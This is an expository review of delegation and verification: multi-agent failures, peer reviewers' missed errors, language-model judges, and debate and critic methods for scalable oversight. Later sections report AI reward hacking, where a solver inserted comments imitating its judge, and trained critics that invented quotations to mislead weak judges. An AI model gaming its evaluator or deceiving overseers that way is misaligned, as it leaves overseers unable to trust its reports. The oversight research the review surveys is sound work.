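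The two accounts mostly agree about when to divide work. Finding one company's directors rarely affects the search for another's, whereas the bird and the background have to match. Anthropic said that most programming has fewer parts that agents can work on at the same time. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, likewise says that the spread of programming agents showed that teams are the wrong tool for focused coding. Anthropic's system used about 15 times as many tokens (word fragments used to measure a model's work) as an ordinary chat, so some of its advantage probably came from doing more work rather than from dividing it well.

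The million-move Towers of Hanoi solution by Meyerson and colleagues required very little communication. The disks have about 3.5 billion possible arrangements, so 32 yes-or-no answers are enough to describe the puzzle's state. Because the strategy determined the next move, no worker needed to know how the disks had reached their current arrangement. The relay players, by contrast, passed on ten pages and still left out information.

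### When agents talk each other out of the right answer

More recent studies support part of Wentworth's argument about persuasive mistakes. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds, on subjects such as medicine, finance and ethics. The runs failed more often because agents left an error uncorrected or settled on the wrong answer together than because of mistakes in the first round. Many failures began only after the agents had seen one another's replies, and agents who started with the right answer sometimes abandoned it to agree with the majority. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often discussion corrected a wrong answer.

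*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar cases in which agents had to estimate probabilities. In one, an agent with a minority view gave it up after criticism from the others. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, but the second closely resembles Wentworth's picture of a claim gaining authority as it moves up a tree.

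*Who Broke the System?* (2026) also offers some evidence on credit assignment. It tests whether AI models can read the record of a failed team and find the agent and the step that caused the failure. In one set of tests, where the investigating models saw the whole record at once, they named the right agent 52% to 69% of the time but the right step only 23% to 38%. The agents had no bonuses to protect, so Wei Dai's explanation for why people misassign credit doesn't apply. However, a better investigator might do much better.

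### What copies do not share

A team of agents may also fail because its members are not good enough at the job. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot test of how well agents keep track of what others know, cites research in which simpler systems generally beat teams at the same cost, and attributes this to coordination rather than the models' capability. But knowing what another agent needs to be told is itself a capability. If next year's models are better at it, some of these failures will disappear even if nobody finds a better way to divide the work. Even the newest models in Kim and colleagues' comparison, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

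Copies of a model don't always have the same goals, because their goals depend heavily on their instructions. Two copies that represent a buyer and a seller will bargain against each other. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the failures of agents that serve different people and keep private information with those on Cemri and colleagues' list. Some kinds of failure occur in both settings, some are more acute when agents serve different people, and others can arise only with separate clients, private information or separate computing environments. An act that serves one client loyally can be a failure for another. Since these agents differ in both their clients and their information, we cannot tell from the comparison how much each difference contributes to the failures.

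HCH could have a version of this problem. A copy of a person has that person's aims, which may not include answering somebody else's questions for 15 minutes. Wentworth imagined a tree made of copies of himself and thought most of them would politely refuse to take part.

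## How well people and models judge work they could not do

A team that shares one goal can still return a wrong answer, and someone has to notice the error. Many people expect this to be easy, because diners who can't cook can still tell when the soup is too salty. A famous conjecture in computer science seems to support them.

P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP, introduced earlier in the discussion of debate, is the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. For example, anyone can check that no two neighbouring countries on a three-coloured map share a colour, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds such a colouring for every large map that has one. Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some answers are much easier to check than to find.

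In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth points out that NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. The P ≠ NP conjecture is therefore only that checking is easier than solving for these problems, which he calls a much less impressive claim. He thinks everyday experience is biased in the same way, because people tend to outsource jobs whose results they can check.

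His counterexample is a program that halts, or eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it halts. For example, a few lines of code can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes. Determining whether that program halts requires settling Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since Christian Goldbach proposed it in 1742.

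One commenter replied that checking an answer need never be much harder than solving the problem, because anyone who can solve it can check the answer by solving it again. This is correct, but it helps only a judge who could have done the work.

### Sending back what is unclear

A critic compared Wentworth's example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a twelve-inch pile is easy, while deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies takes very precise instruments. But a customer who receives the borderline pile can ask for a taller one, just as a customer who receives the Goldbach program can ask for one that obviously stops.

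Another commenter said the worker should supply a proof along with the answer, so that the judge can reject any proof that is too hard to follow. This can make judging much easier. For example, nobody has managed to factor the number RSA-2048, but anyone given the two primes its makers multiplied could check the multiplication at once. However, the judge would also reject right answers that have no short justification, including much of what an experienced expert knows.

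Wentworth replied that the strategy fails against an adversary, who looks for answers that fool both the judge and the judge's tests, so the judge sees nothing unclear to send back. He added that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem carried a death sentence. The critic answered that under the same penalty nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That chance is enough when a caught cheat loses more than the fraud was worth and the delegator can survive the frauds that get through.

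The critic also thought that people can easily confirm a security hole once someone shows it to them. He had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write harmless-looking code that does something harmful, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the trick when someone pointed it out. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice the cases that are hard to recognise, so not having seen any is weak evidence against them. Another reader objected that a judge who fixes each reported fault still doesn't know whether any remain.

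A wrong answer can look clear to a judge even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the flaw. Kempe was sincere, and his readers were experts, but they had no reason to send the proof back because they thought they understood it.

### A hundred answers

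The damage depends on how many wrong answers the judge catches. Suppose a worker returns 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Catches 30% of wrong answers, rejects 10% of right ones | 14 | 72 | 16% |
| Catches 90% of wrong answers, rejects 10% of right ones | 2 | 72 | 3% |

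The judge in the middle row rejects eight right answers along with six wrong ones. Having the worker redo rejected answers does not help much. If the new answers are also 80% right, and the judge keeps sending work back until 100 answers have passed, about 16 of them will be wrong. The difference between judges is larger when the work is harder. If half of the 100 original answers are wrong, the weak judge accepts 80, of which 35 are wrong (44%), and the strong one accepts 50, of which 5 are wrong (10%).

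A weak judge who only screens answers still helps a little, but choosing the answer that the judge likes most can be worse than choosing at random. Suppose that 2% of the worker's answers are wrong but so persuasive that the judge prefers them to any right answer, and another 18% are wrong in ways the judge can see. A random choice is wrong 20% of the time. The judge's favourite is wrong only about 6% of the time when there are three answers to choose from, but 18% of the time with ten and 87% with 100, because a larger set is more likely to contain a persuasive wrong answer (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.87).

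Training a model on a judge's approval in effect means choosing from an enormous number of attempts, so a judge that does well in a small trial may still be a bad guide for training.

### Planted errors

Researchers can measure what a judge misses by planting errors in the work. Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and two colleagues (1998) took a paper that the journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of them on average. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to how many they found. Smith (1997) reported in *Peer review*, an editorial on the trial, that no one found more than five and 16% found none. If every reviewer had had an independent 25% chance of finding each weakness, only about 10% would have found none, so some reviewers were probably much less thorough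 than others.

A larger trial produced similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. Each reviewer received the same three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of academic publishing, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. They found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or about 30%, and the training helped only slightly. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about the context of a study.

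A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw may see no point in listing eight more, so these averages probably understate what the reviewers noticed. But this explanation doesn't apply to reviewers who did not recommend rejection. Fewer than 40% of them reported biased randomisation, the error that reviewers found most often. This fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments can make its result worthless.

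Reviewers' opinion of a paper's conclusion can affect how hard they look for errors. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave the identical methods higher marks in the positive one.

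The journals had picked all these reviewers for their knowledge of medicine. Outsiders would presumably find fewer errors, although none of the trials tested this. The reviewers probably scored low more because they lacked time or attention than because they lacked expertise, and a delegator could partly make up for that by paying for a more careful review.

Knowledge of research methods seems to help reviewers judge papers. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (2007) reports a randomised trial in which adding a methods expert to the reviewers improved the final papers, while sending reviewers a checklist had no significant effect. A later review, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016), combined four such trials, with 616 reviewers in total, and found no effect from training, though its estimate was imprecise. A statistician can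 find a fault in a heart study without being a cardiologist, so a delegator who cannot hire someone from the field may still gain from hiring an expert in research methods.

### Understanding the work first

Programmers review each other's code before adding it to a shared program. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied this practice at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). They interviewed 17 developers and watched them work, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified 570 review comments. Most participants said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only about 14% of the comments were about defects, and many of those were about small logic errors.

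Reviewers struggled most to understand the change and the reason for it. Those who already knew the files gave more useful comments, while those who did not tended to comment on style and other surface details. These were professional programmers who could have written most of the code under review, but they lacked context. A client who hires a skilled outsider to check a program should therefore expect to pay for the time the outsider needs to learn how it works.

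The best evidence on people who lack the expertise comes from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions, and other specialists in the same subject got 65% of them right. People who had or were studying for doctorates in other subjects got 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on the average question. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so 34% is the score expected from people who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest.

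The outsiders only had to recognise the right answer among the options, so the test is closer to judging an answer than to producing one. Even so, intelligence, time and web access were not nearly enough for them to do it well. However, Rein and colleagues paid the question writers extra for questions that outsiders got wrong, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary questions. The outsiders also saw no reasons for or against any option, whereas a delegator can usually ask the worker to explain.

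### Judges that solve the question again

AI developers often have one language model grade another's answers, and several recent studies test whether a model can grade answers to questions it cannot solve. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, assume that a judge without a reference answer solves the question itself and approves any answer that matches its own. If the judge solves a share c of the questions and each has k options, it approves right answers at a rate of c. It approves a wrong answer only when it has picked the same wrong option, which happens at a rate of (1 − c)/(k − 1) if its mistakes are spread evenly.

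A judge that solves 60% of four-option questions approves 60% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones. If we compare its scores for a random right answer and a random wrong one, breaking ties with a coin flip, the right answer wins 73% of the time. A judge that solves 25% of the questions, no better than guessing, approves right and wrong answers equally often, so it is useless. Even a fairly competent judge can be useless if it tends to make the same mistakes as the worker.

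Chen and colleagues tested this by having a Claude Sonnet model grade a smaller Claude model's answers. Easy questions get more right answers, so a judge could seem accurate just by giving high scores on easy questions. To control for this, the researchers compared right and wrong answers to the same question where they could.

| Questions | Share the judge solved itself | Highest success rate the theory allows | How often a right answer beat a wrong one |
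|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | 27% | 54% | 49% |
| Facts, free answers | 57% | 78% | 73.5% |
| GPQA's hardest questions, four options | 63% | 75% | 73.5% (not adjusted for difficulty) |

Four models from other developers showed the same pattern. One of them, DeepSeek's V4-flash, solved 73% of the GPQA questions and judged answers to them fairly well, but it solved 8% of the mathematics problems and judged answers to those worse than chance. A smaller Claude model judged GPQA answers better than the theory allows, perhaps because seeing a proposed answer helped it, or because the researchers could not adjust that result for difficulty. The theory applies only to questions with one right answer, when the judge has no outside evidence and no quick way to check the answer.

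The researchers then had the judge decide which changes to make to a model's instructions. A program repeatedly revised a page of instructions and kept a revision only if the judge preferred the answers it led to. In mathematics, the model ended up getting 24% of its test answers right, compared with 35% when coin tosses decided which revisions to keep. They ran each version only twice, but every run with the judge did worse than every run with coin tosses, much as one would expect from the example of the persuasive wrong answers. On factual questions, a better judge accepted no harmful revisions but rejected 44% of the useful ones, and the model did no better than with coin tosses.

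A bigger or more expensive judge is not always better. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), an expensive model praised a bug in a programming task that it solved in only one of three attempts. A cheaper model that solved the task every time did not make this mistake. With so few tasks and attempts, this is only an illustration, but it fits the theory.

Other results show that models can sometimes judge better than they solve. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve very hard mathematics problems and then check their own solutions step by step. All three judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a low bar, because a model that approved every step would make the two shares equal. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that small models became much better at checking their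 own and other models' solutions after training specifically for it. Such training presumably needs many solutions that somebody already knows to be right or wrong.

The advantage may disappear for plain facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a study that found no advantage when a model answered factual questions. An answer that a poet was born in 1811 rather than 1812 has no working to check, so a judge must know the date or look it up.

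### What slips past a model judge

Model judges' mistakes are mostly wrong answers accepted, not right answers rejected. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models, accepting wrong answers made up 60% to 65% of the best judges' mistakes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), eight judges graded answers to 500 competition mathematics problems, and together accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. At these rates, if 20 out of 100 answers were wrong, judges would accept about 85, and about 10 of those (12%) would be wrong.

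Adding more judges helps less when they accept the same wrong answers, as they often did here. Of the 11,015 wrong answers, a third were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the share would have been only about 15%.

Model judges find it particularly hard to notice what a solution leaves out. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gave model judges worked solutions with a necessary step deleted and asked whether the answer followed. The judges passed these solutions 78% to 99% of the time. The largest judge flagged 29% of solutions with an invented fact, 5% of those with a missing step, and 2% of intact ones. To notice a missing step, a judge has to work out what should have been there, whereas an invented fact is on the page. The largest model tested was small by current standards, so today's largest models may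 do better.

Most of these problems shrink when the judge has a correct answer to compare with. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that a small, weak judge with good reference answers agreed with human graders more often than a much stronger judge with references written by a model. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's summary of the study, adds that the judges did badly on questions they could not answer themselves. References help a delegator in schools and benchmarks, where somebody already has the answers, but none exist for a question nobody has answered before.

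### A novice between two experts

People who can't judge an answer often have to judge whoever gave it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagines a novice who hears two experts disagree, like the patient whose advisers disagree about laser eye surgery, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use:

- the arguments the two experts give for their own views and against each other's;
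- how many other experts agree with each;
- what people who assess experts think of them, including the qualifications they have awarded;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman thinks a novice who cannot check an expert's claims can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other keeps avoiding them. This is some evidence, though a good talker can seem to win. Agreement from other experts counts only if they formed their views at least partly independently. A hundred disciples who repeat whatever their teacher says add no evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion. Similarly, the eight model judges that accepted the same wrong answers provided less evidence than eight independent opinions would.

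Relying on qualifications means trusting the people who grant them, who must themselves be judged, and qualifications may not distinguish well among people who all have them. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 experienced reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics predicted good reviewing, and *Peer Review*, a later overview, reports that no identifiable kind of training or experience did. A medical degree can still help a client tell a surgeon from an impostor, but a client who has ruled out the impostors can't learn much more from qualifications.

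An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to find out. If the clinic that recommends laser surgery also sells it, the patient has a reason to discount the advice but can't know by how much, and the surgery may still be a good idea.

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of the five. A novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but can check on the day whether it happens. After enough correct predictions, the novice has good reason to trust the astronomer about things nobody else can see.

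Telling a good adviser from a mediocre one takes a fairly long record. If one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, and each makes ten predictions, the worse adviser will do at least as well about 22% of the time. With 50 predictions each, the chance falls to about 2%. Few patients can find 50 comparable predictions by their surgeon, and few clients of any kind can find that many when the work takes years.

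### Repairs nobody needed

A track record also requires that somebody can see how the work turned out. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" in 1973 for a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. A shopper can inspect a shirt before buying it, and a diner knows after the meal whether it was good. But a driver whose garage replaces a working gearbox gets back a car that runs well, and may recommend the garage to friends.

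Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter (2016) tested how sellers of such goods behave. They put a faulty memory module into computers that otherwise worked and took them to about 60 repair shops in Austria. In some shops the customer mentioned that insurance would cover the bill. The average repair cost about €70 without that remark and about €129 with it. Most of the difference came from shops replacing more parts than necessary and charging for more hours.

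Customers in both groups knew equally little about computers, so the difference came from what the shops expected them to care about. A delegator who can't tell whether work was necessary may do better by changing the worker's incentives. For example, a customer could pay one shop a fixed fee to find the fault and another shop to repair it. The first shop then has no reason to invent faults, though it may not look very hard for real ones.

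The experimenters could measure the overcharging because they had broken the computers themselves and knew what was wrong. Delegators who don't know the field can use the same method by paying someone who does to prepare a few jobs with known faults, then mixing these in with the real ones. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* screened its model judges in a similar way, giving each a few tasks with hidden checks. The screening cost about 3 pence for the cheaper judge and 15 pence for the expensive one. Such tests cover only the kinds of fault that someone thought to include, and they work only if the worker can't tell them from real jobs.

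## Whether critics, debates and step-by-step checks make up for what a judge lacks

A delegator can plant faults to find out how much a judge misses, and then whether it helps to add a critic, a debate, or a procedure in which people check an argument one step at a time.

Some experiments use harder questions than others, so raw scores are difficult to compare. A better measure is how much of the gap between an unaided judge and an expert the help closes:

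share of the gap closed = (accuracy with help − accuracy alone) / (expert's accuracy − accuracy alone)

Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time alone and 75% with help, and an expert is right 90% of the time. The help has closed 15 of the 30 points between the judge and the expert, or half the gap. If the judge had started at 40% and risen to 55%, the same 15 points would be only 30% of the 50-point gap. The share is negative if help makes the judge worse. AI researchers use a closely related measure called "performance gap recovered", which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits to Collin Burns and colleagues, who used it to measure how much of its ability a strong model keeps when a weaker model labels its training examples.

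The measure doesn't distinguish a judge who accepts bad work from one who rejects good work. It is also unreliable when the gap is small, because a change of one or two points can look like a great success.

### One step of an argument each

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking groups to build answers out of small pieces and asked them to judge finished answers instead. It reasoned that checking is often easier than answering, and that if experts can produce good answers, nobody needs to rebuild them from parts.

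Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the first version. A judge has to decide what a reviewer thinks of an album, but may read at most 650 characters of the review, which is never all of it. Two experts have read the whole review. One answers honestly, and the other tries to convince the judge of a plausible wrong answer. The judge may ask up to six questions, and neither expert can misquote the review. The experts give rival answers to those questions too, so each question goes to a new judge with the same limits, and so on until some judge can decide without asking anything.

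Ought had hoped that people would discover good strategies by playing to win, but many of the tricks they found applied only to album reviews. In one extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without settling the original question. Ought later let the two experts agree on a single branch to explore, much as debaters do. Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

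The next experiment (Ought, 2020) replaced the questions with claims about reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. Someone who had read a review wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The writer supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second reader picked quotations that counted against each step. Each participant then saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely its claim was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

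| | Arguments that passed | Arguments that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 arguments for true claims | 10 | 14 |
| 25 arguments for false claims | 1 | 24 |

The group was right about 34 of the 49 arguments, or 69%. Participants who saw only the claims, with no argument, did no better than chance. Only one of the 11 arguments that passed was for a false claim, which suits a delegator who mainly wants to avoid accepting false claims, but the group also rejected more than half of the good arguments.

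These results are the best case, because Ought chose the rule for combining estimates after seeing the data. Participants disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they thought most claims were more likely true than not, even the false ones. The rule behind the table therefore took almost the lowest estimate for each step and failed the step if that estimate was below 23%, so one sceptic could cause a whole argument to be rejected. When Ought instead took the middle estimate and required at least 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. Tuning the rule in the same way gave 55% accuracy even for claims with no argument at all. Ought called the method brittle because few of the possible rules worked well.

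Participants often failed to notice when evidence was missing. One argument was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. All four subclaims sounded relevant, but the reviewer was glad about the spread of the film's artistic view of history. The second reader couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and there was no sentence to quote for something the review left out. In another case, the words "kids" and "brats" seemed to show that a group of activists were in high school. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for that was scattered throughout the review.

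Ought's staff wrote the claims and the arguments for them, and they picked claims that would suit short arguments. Two-level arguments did not do clearly better than one-level ones (69% against 65%), although factored cognition works only if extra levels help. Ought ended these experiments in late 2019 and went on to build Elicit, a tool for forecasters, so it never tested the deeper trees it had planned.

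When the worker is a model, splitting a question can also make its written steps a better guide to how it reached its answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), a model answered each subquestion separately, without seeing the original question. It got 81.8% of the final answers right, compared with 86.0% when it reasoned through the whole question at once. But when the researchers inserted mistakes into the steps, the final answer changed about 34% of the time, compared with 10% for ordinary reasoning. A judge gains little from checking steps that the answer doesn't depend on, so the loss of four points might be worth accepting.

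### Debates about a text the judge has not read

The debate experiments from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest, because they used much weaker models than today's. In an early one, from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues showed people arguments for both a right and a wrong answer to hard questions about long passages. The arguments did not make people more accurate, and neither did a second round of counter-arguments.

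*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions of the same kind, about science fiction stories, but allowed longer exchanges. The debaters were people who had read the story, many from New York University's debating team. They could reveal short extracts, which the software marked as genuine. The judge, who had not read the story, could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser, whom the researchers told to defend the wrong answer half the time.

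In a third of the judges' mistakes, the judge stopped after one round or right after changing their mind, so nobody could answer the judge's final reasoning. In 46%, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. With a single adviser, 52% of mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the evidence. Better debaters should make the honest side's oversights rarer, but a better adviser would probably hide the evidence more effectively. When GPT-4 took the debaters' place, debate had no advantage over a single adviser.

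Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) then found gains with AI debaters on the same kind of hidden text. Later that year, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, led by Zachary Kenton, tested AI judges on a wider set of tasks, including mathematics and programming. On tasks without hidden text, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

### What a quotation cannot supply

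A judge who hasn't read a story may still be an excellent reader. If the question is whether the captain knew about the leak, a debater can quote the line in which he orders the pumps started. That gives the judge the one fact they lacked, and they understand the line as well as the debater does. The software guarantees that the line is in the story.

Suppose two radiologists disagree about a scan. The judge has the whole scan, so neither radiologist has anything to reveal. One points to a pale patch and calls it a tumour, while the other calls it a scar. Telling them apart takes training that the judge lacks. The radiologists can't quote that training, and no software can verify it. They can quote a textbook, but the judge then has to decide whether its description fits this patch, which is the original problem.

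Experiments with withheld text measure how well debaters can pass facts to a competent reader. Some disputes between experts depend on such facts, like the version of a code library, which the judge could look up. But when a dispute depends on a skill, debaters face the difficulty that Barnes and Christiano found in physics, where an expert may be right but have no argument that a layperson can check.

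### Current models and subjects people don't know

A test of missing expertise has to give the judge the same evidence as the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this than the earlier studies with human judges. In it, 507 people recruited online judged claims about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true claim and another defended a false one, for three turns each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

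The table applies the gap measure to this study and the earlier ones, counting the researchers' own answers as an expert's 100%.

| Judges and help | Alone | With help | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one step each (Ought) | 50% | 69% | 39% |
| People, single adviser on a hidden story (Michael and colleagues) | 50% | 74% | 48% |
| People, debate on a hidden story (Michael and colleagues) | 50% | 84% | 68% |
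| People, debate on an unfamiliar subject (Carro and colleagues) | 41% | 58% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2, the same debates | 85% | 90% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, the same debates | 85% | 79% | −43% |

The 28% probably overstates how much debate helped. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, because the researchers had arranged for about half of its members to start with a false belief about the subject. Anything that shook their confidence and made them guess would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The percentages suggest that the group had 92 members, in which case 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. On the other hand, combining the votes of small groups raised accuracy from 43% to 62.5%, and judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not help.

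AI judges gave mixed results. Of the five large models that judged without instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 clearly improved. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%.

The subjects were unfamiliar, but the judges were mostly missing facts. One question depended on whether supersonic airliners had ever carried passengers, which anyone can understand once they hear of Concorde. The judges couldn't look anything up and had no certified quotations, so they had to decide which debater sounded right. In an earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 and were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

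### Critics and their false alarms

A critic is simpler than a pair of debaters. The worker gives an answer, the critic says what is wrong with it, and the judge decides. Two studies from 2022 and 2024 found that model-written criticism helped people notice flaws in summaries and code, but that the critics also reported problems that did not exist.

Suppose 20 out of 100 answers are wrong. A critic objects to 18 of these and also to 20 of the 80 right ones, so more than half of its objections are false alarms. A judge who can check each objection accepts 82 answers, of which only two are wrong. A judge who can't check them must either reject all 38 answers the critic objected to, including the 20 right ones, or ignore the critic and accept all 20 wrong answers.

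In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming problems and visual puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. They paired five stronger models with weaker judges. In three pairings, a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that weighs right and wrong answers equally, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no difference. Almost all of the improvement came from one written criticism. A second adviser on the worker's side did not help in the same way, and neither did further rounds of argument.

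The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In one of the pairings where the critic did not help, a review of the judge's correct verdicts found that it had worked through the answer itself in at least 67% of them without a critic, but in at most 31% with one. With a critic, it otherwise mostly summarised what the two sides had said. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

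A delegator outside her field can easily meet the first condition, because almost any competent critic will know more than she does. The second is harder. The music school's owner could have used two clocks to check an objection about Berlin, but she could not have checked an objection about how the calendar stored its data.

Some judges may do better when the two sides try to agree than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers settle their differences step by step. The weakest judges were 6.3% more accurate with this procedure, while two stronger judges were 3.7% and 2.8% less accurate. Weak judges may find an agreed answer easier to follow, but if both advisers make the same mistake, they will agree on it.

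### What happens when critics learn to win

Critics not trained for the role may be quite honest. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, they erred mostly by approving bad answers rather than inventing faults. Training could change that, because rewarding a critic for convincing the judge gives it an incentive to raise false alarms.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with approval from a weaker Gemini model, the judge, as its only reward. The judge's approval kept rising, but after a while the solutions got worse. The solver had learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

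The researchers then also trained the same model to act as a critic, rewarding it whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed about as accurate throughout training, and the solver stopped posing as the judge. At its best, the solver got 74.7% of new problems right, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers used an answer key instead of a judge. The critic therefore closed 45% of the gap between having no critic and having an answer key, though this measures the accuracy of the trained solvers, not of the judges. It matters more that the solver's accuracy did not collapse later, because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

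The critic found steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, even when told to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply helped. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that training debaters will normally teach them to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They limited critics to 150 words, which could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

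They also used the answer key to reward a critic for persuading the judge of whichever side was correct. The critic learned this only slowly, although a separate test showed that the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Knowing the answer was evidently much easier for the model than getting a weaker judge to accept it.

### Whether persuasion favours the truth

In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems had out-persuaded expert human debaters. This should worry anyone who relies on a single adviser. Suppose an adviser defends the right answer half the time, and the judge believes it in 70% of the cases where it is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong. The judge then reaches the right answer 65% of the time. If the adviser becomes more persuasive, so that the judge believes it in 90% of the cases where it is right and 80% of the cases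 where it is wrong, the judge reaches the right answer only 55% of the time.

In a debate both sides become more persuasive, so the result depends on which side gains more. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more accurate answers, but the text hidden from the judges contained quotations that favoured the true side. A liar who has to work around genuine quotations is at a disadvantage, so the true side may lose much of its advantage without them.

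Carro and colleagues had AI judges discuss a debate among themselves. In panels of seven copies of one model, minority judges who had the right answer gave it up 17% of the time, while those who had the wrong answer adopted the right one only 9% of the time. With seven judges drawn from different models, the figures were 11% and 28%. The researchers had told each judge beforehand what to believe about the subject, so these results may not apply to judges with beliefs of their own. They still suggest that the mix of judges affects whether discussion leads them to the right answer.

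### A test with nothing withheld

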